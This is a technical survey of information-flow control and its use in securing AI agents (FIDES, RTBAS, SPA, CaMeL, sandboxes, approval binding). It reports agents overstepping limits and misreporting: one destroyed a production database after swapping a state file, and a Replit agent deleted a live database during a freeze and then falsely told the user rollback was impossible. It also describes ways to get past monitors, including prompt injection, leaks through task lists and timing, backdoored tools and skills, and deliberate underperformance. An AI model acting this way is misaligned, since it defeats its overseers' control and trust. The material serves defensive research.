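Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named the class of requirements that includes noninterference. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program obeys it if each of its traces belongs to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of such sets, so it accepts or rejects all of a program's traces as a group. Most languages for writing rules can't express requirements like these. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and their co-authors (2014) point out that standard temporal logics refer to a single path at a time, and they propose two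 logics that can refer to several at once. The logic behind CaMeLoT's AG rules is one of the standard ones.

Noninterference is undecidable, so practical mechanisms attach a label to each piece of data and enforce rules about labels. Strict enough rules guarantee noninterference but also reject some harmless programs.

### Typing assignments and branches

Russo and Sabelfeld use a type checker with two labels, low for public data and high for secret data. Write t ⊔ u for the higher of two labels. The checker goes through the program line by line and keeps a table Γ of every variable's current label. It also keeps a label called pc, for "program counter", which records whether reaching the current line depended on a secret. The notation pc ⊢ Γ {c} Γ′ means that command c changes the labels from Γ to Γ′. The rule for assignment is:

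if e has label t under Γ, then pc ⊢ Γ {x := e} Γ[x ↦ pc ⊔ t].

The variable x gets the label of the assigned expression or the label of the decisions that led to the assignment, whichever is higher. The t covers explicit flows and the pc covers implicit ones. The rule for branching raises pc inside both branches:

if e has label t under Γ, and pc ⊔ t ⊢ Γ {cᵢ} Γ′ for i = 1, 2, then pc ⊢ Γ {if e then c₁ else c₂} Γ′.

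If the two branches leave a variable with different labels, the checker uses the higher one from then on. It rejects a program only for sending something to a channel whose label is lower than pc ⊔ t, never for an assignment.

In the contract example, the condition "the contract contains the clause" has a high label, so pc is high in the branch that sends the email. Maria isn't supposed to know about the clause, so her inbox counts as a low channel. The checker therefore rejects the program, whatever the email contains.

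Because labels can change from line to line, the checker accepts `secret := 0; if secret then public := 1`. The first command overwrites the secret, so the branch reveals nothing. A checker that gives each variable one label for the whole program would reject this.

### A leak in three lines

A monitor can track changing labels while the program runs. In a simple version that Russo and Sabelfeld describe, the monitor updates a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it. The label becomes high if the assigned expression involves a high variable, or if the assignment is inside a branch or loop whose condition does. Otherwise it becomes low. This program defeats the monitor:

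```
public := 1; temp := 0
if secret then temp := 1
if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0
```

The table shows each variable's value and label after each line.

| After line | `public`, secret = 1 | `temp`, secret = 1 | `public`, secret = 0 | `temp`, secret = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, low | 0, low | 1, low | 0, low |
| 2 | 1, low | 1, high | 1, low | 0, low |
| 3 | 1, low | 1, high | 0, low | 0, low |

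Either way, `public` ends up equal to the secret and still has a low label, so the monitor would let the program publish it. The mistake happens on line 2 when the secret is 0. The program skips the assignment, so the monitor does not change the label of `temp`, even though the value of `temp` now reveals the secret. Line 3 then appears to depend only on public data.

The type checker avoids this mistake because it examines the assignment on line 2 whether or not the program will execute it. It marks `temp` as high, then marks `public` as high at line 3, and rejects any attempt to publish `public`.

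### What a purely dynamic monitor cannot do

Russo and Sabelfeld proved that better rules for updating labels can't solve this problem if the monitor meets two conditions:

- It does not look ahead, so its decisions don't depend on commands that the program has yet to reach.
- It does not look aside, so its decisions don't depend on commands in branches that the program didn't take.

According to their theorem, no such monitor can both prevent leaks and leave every program that the type checker accepts unchanged.

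The proof uses two harmless variants of the three-line program, each with a fourth line that publishes `public`. The first variant replaces the assignment on line 3 with `skip`, so it always publishes 1. The type checker accepts this variant, so the monitor must let it run. When the secret is 1, the variant differs from the leaky program only in a branch that neither takes. The monitor can't inspect that branch, so it must also let the leaky program publish 1. The second variant replaces the assignment on line 2 with `skip`, so it always publishes 0. By the same argument, the monitor must let the leaky program publish 0 when the secret is 0. The monitor therefore lets the leaky program publish the secret whether it is 0 or 1.

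The theorem doesn't apply to a monitor that is stricter than the type checker. One design that Russo and Sabelfeld discuss halts the program whenever it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. It would halt the leaky program on line 2 if the secret is 1, and let it publish 0 if the secret is 0. An observer could still learn the secret from the halt, but the theorem's definition of a leak doesn't count information revealed only because a program stops making progress. Russo and Sabelfeld consider this acceptable because an attacker could extract a long secret only very slowly that way, but a single halt could reveal the whole secret if the secret is whether a clause exists.

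When labels are fixed, however, so that every variable keeps the label it had at the start, a sound monitor accepts runs of strictly more programs than the corresponding type checker. For example, if a program publishes a secret when a public variable is true and publishes 1 when it is false, the checker rejects the program because of the first branch, while the monitor allows every run that takes the second. The three-line trick no longer works, because `temp` can't change its label. If `temp` is low, the monitor stops the assignment on line 2, and if it is high, the monitor stops the one on line 3. TACIT's wrapper for secrets is much like a fixed high label, since a program can transform wrapped text but not unwrap it.

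### Monitors that read the other branch

A *hybrid monitor* also analyzes the branches a program doesn't take. Le Guernic and colleagues built an early one. When a program finishes a branch that depended on a secret, their monitor analyzes the skipped branch and also marks as secret every variable that branch could have changed. In the three-line program with a secret of 0, the monitor finds the skipped `temp := 1` on line 2 and marks `temp`. Line 3 now depends on a marked variable, so the monitor also marks `public`, as it does when the secret is 1.

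If the program then tries to publish `public` outside any secret branch, the monitor can print a default message instead. Inside a secret branch, it has to suppress the output completely, because even a default message would show which branch the program took. An email to Maria that said "content withheld" would reveal the clause as clearly as one that said "Please call me".

Hybrid monitors can accept everything the type checker accepts and more. Le Guernic and colleagues describe a program that copies a secret into `tmp` if a public input passes one test, and copies `tmp` into its output if the same input passes another test. If no input passes both tests, the program never leaks the secret, but a type checker would usually reject it because it doesn't detect that the tests exclude each other. The monitor tracks which tests the current input passes, so it can allow the run.

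None of this contradicts the earlier theorem of Hamlen and colleagues that monitors can enforce everything static checks can. Their monitor receives the program's text, so it can examine both the code that has yet to run and the branches that aren't taken. Le Guernic and colleagues cite that theorem in support of their approach. For information flow, then, whether a mechanism can read the branches that aren't taken matters more than whether it works before or during execution.

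### Branches that exist only in the model

Le Guernic and colleagues say that extending their monitor to richer languages mainly requires precise knowledge of the program's control flow. In an ordinary agent loop, nobody has that knowledge unless a plan states the branches the agent didn't take. Without a plan, those branches exist only in the model's weights.

An agent can reproduce the three-line leak without any program by using a shared task list in place of `temp`. Suppose the agent adds the entry "hold" to the list if the contract contains the clause. The next day, in a new session, it reads the list and emails Maria "Please go ahead" unless it finds a hold. If the clause is there, the agent finds the entry, which has a confidential label, and sends nothing. If the clause isn't there, the agent never added an entry, so the list still has its public label and the monitor allows the email.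 Maria can therefore infer from the agent's silence that the clause exists.

A declared plan that includes "if the contract contains the clause, add a hold" would let a hybrid monitor detect that the task list depends on the contract even when no hold is added, provided the harness enforces the plan. Without a plan, the company can give the task list a fixed confidential label. The second session would then have to treat even an empty list as confidential, so the monitor would block the email.

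*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns about a similar problem with pairs of tools. If one tool can send private messages and another returns sent messages labelled as public, an agent can get private information relabelled as public by sending it to the user in a message and reading the message back. Whoever labels the tools has to consider what information each one can get from the others.

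### Labelled text in a model's context

A language model's response could depend on anything in its prompt, whereas an assignment in a program shows which variables influence the result. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give each response the combined label of everything the model read. Their Microsoft system, FIDES, tracks these labels as an agent runs and checks every tool call against them.

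Each label has a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity part, which marks its source as trusted or untrusted. Only people on every source's list may read combined data. If Ana and Maria may read one document and Maria and Tom may read another, only Maria may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted if either document is.

FIDES then applies two basic policies. An agent may make a consequential tool call, such as paying a bill, only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. It may send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The second policy limits what an email can disclose and to whom, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection from making the agent send one.

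The drawback is that labels accumulate. Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted contract, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, because the contract stays in its prompt. Under the first policy, it can't even send the email the user asked for. Each new document can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. Researchers call this *label creep*, and a long enough session may end with almost every action forbidden.

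FIDES slows this down by keeping restricted text out of the prompt. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. For the original office task, the agent would work as follows.

1. It reads both versions of the contract. FIDES stores their text in variables, so the context stays trusted.
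2. It asks a separate model without tools to summarise them. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, which has the contract's label.
3. It emails the variable to Maria. The planning model chose this call without reading the contract, so a policy can allow it even though the body is untrusted, as long as Maria may read the contract.

As in CXI, the rule for the recipient can be stricter than the rule for the message, so the directory's address for Maria would still need approval. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes the whole program in advance, FIDES uses a planning model that chooses one step at a time. The model can open a variable if it needs the contents, but doing so places the context under stricter rules.

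### Releasing one bit

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about restricted data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. The planning model needs to know whether there is a request, but it doesn't need to read the email. FIDES lets it ask a separate model a true-or-false question and records the answer's type in the answer's label. A policy can then allow a consequential action that depends on an untrusted true-or-false answer, because an attacker could influence the answer but couldn't fit an instruction into one bit.

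This is a form of *controlled release*, a deliberate exception to the label rules. It works better against injected instructions than against leaks. The answer to "Does the contract contain an exclusivity clause?" is also one bit, but in the example that bit is the entire secret. If the policy treats all such answers as harmless, the agent can read the answer and reveal it by sending "Please call me". Small releases also add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish over a million possibilities.

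FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy* rather than noninterference. This means that for any fixed sequence of steps, the publicly visible effects don't depend on secret data. The guarantee doesn't cover which sequence the agent chooses, or side channels such as timing. According to Costa and colleagues, full noninterference would practically forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has called a tool that may read a secret. That would be too restrictive for most office work, so explicit secrecy is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't cover the kind of leak that "Please call me" creates.

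### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, averaging the results over five runs. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. "Variables only" means an agent that could pass restricted data between tools but not examine it.

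| Agent | Policies enforced | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary | yes | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only | yes | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES | no | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | yes | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Because of label creep, enforcing the policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES recovered a little over a third of that loss. In travel and banking, FIDES did slightly worse than the agent with variables only, apparently because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that restricted its context. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%. Current models are much stronger and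 would probably handle variables better still.

Even better models can't complete every task under FIDES, which by design blocks several banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. One task that should have failed succeeded by accident. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts, which were trusted, and never opened their untrusted descriptions, so its context stayed trusted and FIDES allowed the change.

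The zeros in the table depend on the researchers' labels, which marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also left out the restricted answer types because few AgentDojo tasks need them, so the experiment doesn't test how safe one-bit releases are.

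### Guessing which text mattered

Zhong and colleagues built RTBAS, which tries to slow the spread of labels by estimating before each step which parts of the prompt the model needs. A *dependency screener* selects the relevant passages, and the next response gets only their combined label. RTBAS then removes from the prompt every passage with a stricter label, so the model can't use text that the combined label doesn't account for. If the resulting tool call would still break a policy, RTBAS asks the user.

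Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history and marks passages as relevant. The other is a small neural network that classifies each passage using attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the prompt affects the response. This network was right 81% of the time on held-out data.

As long as the labels are correct, a wrong guess by the screener makes the agent less useful but doesn't compromise security. If the screener leaves out a restricted passage that the agent needs, the agent has to work without it. If an injected instruction causes the screener to classify the passage containing it as relevant, the next call becomes untrusted and needs the user's approval.

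With GPT-4o on 629 AgentDojo attack cases, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policies. The policies didn't cover one workspace case, where the possible injection was in text that RTBAS trusted because the user had written it. The researchers didn't simulate users, so RTBAS skipped any call that needed approval. Under attack, RTBAS lowered task completion by less than 1 percentage point when the language model did the screening, and by 3 points with attention scores. Without an attack, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively. Slack was again the hardest domain, with 22% and 33% of tasks completed, because many of its tasks involve acting on text from untrusted websites. On banking tasks, screening roughly doubled the cost and running time.

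To test for accidental leaks, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks about payments, flights and shopping. A good system should ask before disclosing private data, but not when a call involves none. The table gives counts for two kinds of error.

| System | Asked needlessly | Withheld data without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Never ask, remove all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
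| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

Withheld data can't leak, but an agent that can't see a credit card number may be unable to book a flight. RTBAS prompts users for approval less often than a system that always does, which should make them more attentive to each prompt. But RTBAS relies on the user's approval to release data, and that check won't stop much if users approve almost everything, as Claude Code's users did.

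### Checking the whole plan

*SPA* (2026) describes a system of the same name that checks labels before any tool runs. The planning model writes a complete plan from six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, processing text with a model that has no tools, showing something to the user, branching and looping. The checker computes labels for the whole plan, much as a type checker computes types for a program. It checks both branches of a condition under the condition's label, so it covers implicit flows that FIDES doesn't.

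If the agent plans to send "Please call me" only when the contract contains the clause, the email inherits the contract's label from the condition. SPA rejects the plan because Maria may not receive data with that label. The rejection reveals nothing about the clause, since SPA hasn't opened the contract yet. The three-line trick doesn't work inside a plan either, because a variable set in one branch isn't available after the branch ends. A tool could still carry the information, as the shared task list did, so somebody has to give that tool's results a strict enough label.

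SPA doesn't let the planning model revise a rejected plan, because the model could keep changing an unsafe plan until the checker happened to accept it. SPA is less strict only with messages to the user, where it removes the forbidden parts and shows the rest.

SPA's integrity rule is coarser than that of FIDES because it sets one minimum trust level for each tool, and every argument has to meet it. If `send_email` requires trusted data, SPA rejects the office task because a summary of an untrusted contract is untrusted. If the company lowers the requirement to let the summary pass, an untrusted address can pass too. *SPA* suggests separate requirements for each argument as future work.

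### Labels that last until the next request

Agents that remember earlier work give an attacker more time. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains the attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. A system that tracks labels only within one request would treat the saved account number as if it had no history.

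SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description of what it represents. The next time the user asks for something, the planning model receives only the description, which it wrote from trusted information. If the plan uses the stored result, the checker restores its original label. The account number is therefore still untrusted on Tuesday, and SPA rejects the payment if the payment tool requires trusted data. If the agent saves a summary of the contract on Monday, it can't send that summary to a supplier on Tuesday unless the supplier is allowed to read the contract.

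The researchers tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks. They also created AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into two to five successive requests so that later ones depend on earlier results. They planted each injection once, at the start. The table gives percentages.

| Benchmark | Planner sees stored values | Label check | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
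|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | – | no | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| AgentDojo | – | yes | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo-MQ | yes | no | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| AgentDojo-MQ | no | no | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| AgentDojo-MQ | no | yes | 35.3 | 0.2 |

On AgentDojo, the fixed plan alone stopped all but four attacks. The label check stopped those four but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. It rejected about 53% of all runs before they started, mostly because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Planning with abstract tools, as ACE does, lowered task completion sharply, to 14.1% without the label check and 6.7% with it, because SPA usually failed to match the abstract tools to installed ones.

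The agent could usually find its earlier results from their descriptions alone. When a later request needed something an earlier one had stored, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the label check and 89.9% with it. Agents that could see the stored values completed only slightly more tasks.

The attack figures for AgentDojo-MQ are weaker evidence about whether the stored values need to be hidden from the planning model. Showing the model these values raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but the attacks were written to hijack an agent as soon as it read them, not to wait for a later request. An attacker who wanted Tuesday's payment wouldn't need an instruction, only an account number that the agent saves on Monday.

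## Effects that neither the plan nor the monitor records

Plans and monitors describe a tool call by its name, arguments and result, and all three can look normal while a malicious tool does something else as well. In 2025 somebody impersonating the email company Postmark published an email tool for agents called `postmark-mcp`. Postmark reports that the publisher built up trust over 15 versions, then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. One added line sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. As the security company Koi points out, an agent using the tool would have seen only that its emails were sent.

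If the office agent had used this tool, its plan would have listed one email to Maria and the monitor would have approved that email, but the attacker would also have received the summary.

### Four integrity properties

Qu and colleagues propose four properties that must all hold for an agent's actions to match the user's intent. They compare the combination to compiler correctness, which requires the compiled program to behave as its source code specifies.

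| Property | Requirement | Violation in the office task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction | the agent obeys the invisible line in the contract |
| Data flow integrity | data goes only where its source permits | the agent types the price into the directory's search box |
| Judgment integrity | irrelevant text doesn't change a decision | a reassuring preamble leads the agent to leave out a price rise |
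| Tool integrity | a tool does only what its interface and documentation declare | the email tool sends a blind copy |

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are sufficient by dividing an agent's work into reasoning about data, constructing a tool call and executing it. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, and tool integrity protects the execution. Constructing the call requires the other two properties, because an attacker could change which tool the agent chooses or which data it passes. The argument concerns attackers, so it doesn't cover honest errors. For example, an agent that picks the wrong Maria from an accurate directory violates none of the four properties. The argument also seems to leave out changes in the world between the agent's decision and its action.

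Qu and colleagues compared eleven defences with these properties, and none fully protected either judgments or tools. Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT assume honest tools, and Soteria's proofs also rely on tools keeping their contracts.

### Skills that do more than they declare

Agents increasingly get abilities from *skills*, packages of written instructions and scripts that anyone can publish and that run with the agent's permissions. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They analysed 31,132 of them, leaving out duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose repositories no longer existed. Of those analysed, 8,126 (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability. Qu and colleagues cite the 26.1% but describe the audit as covering all 42,447 skills.

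In this audit, "vulnerability" includes both code that steals passwords and merely careless code, such as a script that installs whatever version of a library is newest. The researchers found patterns they rated as severe, such as disguised code or hidden instructions, in 5.2% of skills. Their scanner combined text patterns with language models. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of its alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Allowing for such errors, Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable. The scanner missed web addresses assembled from pieces, malicious instructions in innocent wording, and code that activates only under certain conditions.

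A vulnerable skill may still do exactly what it declares, so the audit doesn't measure tool integrity. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. The paper compares the capabilities that each skill's description declares with those that its code and instructions use, drawing both from a list of 29, such as reading files or opening network connections. Of 49,943 skills in one registry, 80.0% used a capability they didn't declare or declared one they didn't use. Most of these mismatches look like poor documentation. A classifier that relied partly on a language model blamed oversight for 81.1% of the mismatches it judged and malice for 18.9%. A registry that rejected every skill with an undeclared capability would therefore exclude many that aren't malicious.

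*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matches each declared behaviour to the steps that implement it. In one example, a skill described as synchronising email also forwards the user's messages to an outside address. On 633 skills, the checker found 89.03% of the inconsistent ones, and 86.85% of its alarms were correct. It missed about one inconsistent skill in nine, even though none of those skills had been written to evade it.

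### Checks below the tool call

A tool can open a file or a network connection only by making a request to the operating system, called a *system call*. A sandbox restricts which system calls a program may make, so it limits the tool even if the tool's description is false.

*AgentBound* (2025) describes a sandbox for Model Context Protocol tools. Each tool server has a manifest listing the capabilities it needs. The user consents to specific permissions, and the server starts inside a container with only those permissions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends read-only files by default, a list of permitted network addresses, limits on memory and processing, and no access to the host computer's credentials.

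These limits should stop an attack that Qu and colleagues describe, in which an image-generating skill sends the user's login key to a remote server. They would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because an email tool has to contact a mail service, and the blind copy presumably left through that service like any other recipient's copy. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a sandbox can't prevent misuse of the permissions it grants.

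The company could enforce its recipient rule from outside the tool's process. *MAP* (2026) does this for databases by limiting the kinds of operation a tool may perform. A mail server that accepted the agent's messages only if Maria was the sole recipient would reject the blind copy.

Software can also record system calls without restricting them. *AgentSight* (2025) points out that logs of tool calls omit what happens in other processes, while records of system calls don't show the agent's purpose, so a harmless upload looks the same as a leak. *MalSkillBench* (2026) partly addresses this by running a suspect skill in a sandbox and checking for the specific connections, file accesses and commands that would confirm a suspected behaviour. Qu and colleagues consider such tests a promising way to compare tools with their declarations. But a test covers only the runs that somebody tries, and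 the first 15 versions of `postmark-mcp` would have passed.

### Text that sways a decision

Suppose the new contract's preamble describes it as a routine renewal with no material changes, and the summarising model leaves out a 15% price rise. The preamble contains no instruction, the agent follows its plan, and the policy permits every call. Qu and colleagues give the example of a submitted paper whose text includes the claim that it is "widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in this field", which leads a reviewing agent to score it too generously.

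They define judgment integrity as an invariance. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted document, J(q, d) the agent's decision, and d ⊕ δ the document with the text δ added. Then for every δ that is irrelevant to the task,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

A text is irrelevant if it wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer.

Anyone can look for violations by having the agent review a paper, adding the boast, and having the agent review it again. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so the tester has to repeat both reviews many times and compare the scores. If the unchanged paper already scores anywhere from 5 to 7, a single 7 after the change doesn't show that the boast raised the score.

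Testing can't show that the property holds, because it covers every irrelevant text, including text that attackers haven't written yet. A monitor can't check it either, because the property compares two runs. It has the same form as noninterference, with the added text in place of the secret.

The definition also depends on a correct reasoner, which testers don't have. The boast is an easy case. A claim that three laboratories have reproduced the result is harder, because it would be relevant if true and the agent may be unable to check it. Invariance isn't sufficient for good judgment, since a reviewer that accepts every paper is also invariant. Testers would also need papers whose quality people already agree on.

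Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that judgment integrity is too vague by arguing that defining it at least exposes a gap that existing defences overlook. They respond to the objection that their four properties are too strong for practical systems by noting that full verification of large programs is also out of reach but still serves as a standard. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to address harm done through text alone. That is a fair limit for a system that controls actions, but it excludes cases such as a manager acting on a misleading summary.

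A partial remedy for some tasks is to give the model less to judge. In Odersky and colleagues' original version of the contract task, a tool first compares the documents, and the model summarises only the differences. This way, ordinary code finds the new price however the supplier describes it, although the model could still play down the price in its summary.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval applies to an action in a particular state of the world, which may change before the action happens. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that use a web browser. Let s₁ be the state when the agent checks, s₂ the state when it acts, and Bind(a, s) the thing that action a affects in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

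s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

For example, an advertisement may load on top of a link while the agent is deciding to click it.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes a much more damaging case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a *state file*. On 26 February 2026 he ran it through Claude Code on a new laptop that didn't have the file, so Terraform treated the existing system as absent and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and copied over the old state file so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. He hadn't noticed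 that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the production system.

The command deleted a course platform that held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

Before the swap, `terraform destroy` would have deleted the duplicates, but afterwards it deleted the production system. A monitor that checked only the command's text would have missed the change, as Grigorev did. He had never approved an exact list of deletions, so strictly speaking his assumption was out of date, rather than an approved plan. He now has the agent generate a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself.

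A lecture from a computing course, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, sets out how to tie an approval to its circumstances.

1. The agent prepares the exact action, with its targets, its values and the conditions it assumes. To publish a quiz, for example, it may assume that no student has attempted the quiz yet.
2. A person approves the action. The approval contains a cryptographic hash of the action's text, expires after 15 minutes and works once.
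3. Just before acting, the software verifies the approval and tests every condition again. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.
4. Afterwards, it records a receipt and compares it with the actual result.

CXI already ties a single-use permission to an exact action, and this procedure also requires that certain conditions in the world hold. In the office task, one condition could be that the contract hasn't changed since the agent summarised it.

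A web page can change between an agent's check and its click. Jiang and colleagues found this weakness widespread among ten open-source browser agents. Checking the page again before each click cut the gap from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but could not close it because a browser offers no way to freeze a page while an agent acts.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the same problem in ordinary tool calls and judged 56 of 66 AgentDojo tasks potentially vulnerable. Their monitor, which watched for risky pairs of tools, detected only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. Merging two calls into one tool was more effective, and cut the average gap on Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. All their defences together cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, evidently on a narrower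 count than the 56 of 66. The evidence is thin, since a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only these two papers on the problem.

Some products have tied approvals to a name instead of to content. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that the code editor Cursor asked users to approve a tool's configuration once and then accepted any later configuration with the same name. An attacker with access to a shared project could wait for a user to approve a harmless command and then replace it with a harmful one. The researchers reported no real attack. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change, even an added space.

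Checking a skill's content isn't enough if the content refers to something outside the check. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR built a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by the firm's own account, reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that the firm then changed what lay behind a link in the skill. Reviewers had approved a text that told agents to fetch further instructions, and those instructions could change at any time. A safer skill would contain its instructions in full, with a hash of the reviewed version, but somebody also has to verify the hash. Trent (2026) describes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* a flaw in four major coding agents, which requested a reviewed version of a plugin by its hash but never verified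 that the code they received matched the hash.

### Effects that arrive later

Cursor ran the commands in that configuration file every time somebody opened the project, so one change to it could keep giving an attacker access. An agent can cause the same kind of delayed effect. Suppose the office agent may also edit files, and the invisible line leads it to add a command to a script that the company's scheduler runs every night. The monitor records a permitted change to a text file. That night, after the agent's run has ended, the script sends the contract outside the company. According to UT Austin's lecture, a program that contacts an outside service directly isn't making a tool call, so the agent's permission rules never apply to it.

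An agent's memory can have the same effect. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that learns a user's private budget in one session and reveals it to a different user in the next. Labels that stay with stored data, as in SPA, can prevent this, but ordinary files don't have them.

*Agent-Warden* (2026) works inside the operating system's kernel and records which processes an agent starts and which files they touch. The company could use this record to require approval before the scheduler runs any script that an agent has changed. A simpler policy would treat writing to a script that something else will run the same as running it. Neither measure helps if the agent leaves an instruction in an online calendar that another agent reads, because *Agent-Warden* covers only files on one machine.

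Odersky and colleagues partly address this with TACIT, in which a file permission from one turn of a conversation is invalid in the next, and classified text stays wrapped throughout a session. An agent can pass another agent only a subset of its own capabilities, and the compiler rejects code that exceeds them. They haven't yet evaluated this with several agents, and TACIT can't constrain a scheduler that runs outside it.

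### Leaks through timing

TACIT hides classified text from the agent's model but doesn't hide how long a program takes. Suppose the agent passes `map` a function that counts to ten billion if a classified contract contains an exclusivity clause and otherwise finishes at once. The compiler accepts the function because it is pure, and the model can infer from the delay whether the clause is present. A function that never finishes when the clause is present would leak the same information.

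If an observer can distinguish k running times, each run reveals at most log₂ k bits. With two running times, zero and ten seconds, an agent could learn a 128-bit key in 128 runs, which would take at most about 21 minutes. An agent is unlikely to do this by accident, so this timing channel matters mainly if the model is hostile or an attacker influences the code it writes.

Other events can carry information in the same way. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an exception that the attacker triggers. The designers also discussed a timing leak, which their implementation mitigates.

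A harness could close the timing channel by returning every result after the same delay, or a wrapped failure if the function hasn't finished by then. The delay must be long enough for the slowest program, so if some need ten minutes, all take ten. Returning results at the next whole minute would be faster, but with ten possible times, each run could reveal up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. For most companies, the fixed delay is worthwhile only for their most sensitive data.

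### Omissions and poor work

An agent summarising the ten changes in a contract can leave one out without breaking any rule about its actions. The omission may be a mistake, but a model could also do poor work on purpose without saying so. A plan check can establish that the agent will call the summarising tool, and a monitor can confirm that it did, but neither measures the quality of the summary.

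The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence either. UT Austin's lecture describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

Checking the outcome is more informative. Grigorev assumed his backups were safe until they disappeared with the database. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it, which would expose a backup that exists but doesn't work. For the contract, a program could list the clauses that differ, and a reader could confirm that the summary covers them all. Research has no such list, so somebody has to redo a sample of the work, which takes a lot of effort and may still miss a good idea that the agent chose not to pursue.

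### Wrong labels and unsafe requests

Systems that track information depend on somebody labelling its sources correctly. Most treat the user's message as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that this fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in untrusted text. If the user pastes the contract into the request instead of naming the file, the system trusts the invisible line as part of the user's message, and CaMeL's planning model reads it before writing the plan. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would make label creep worse. An interface could automatically mark pasted text as untrusted, which would help unless that text is the request itself.

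Users also delegate authority on purpose. Under Qu and colleagues' definition, a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe authorises the steps that fall within the scope of that delegation. Qu and colleagues give no rule for determining the scope. It can reasonably include a step to buy flour, but not one to email the user's address book to the cook.

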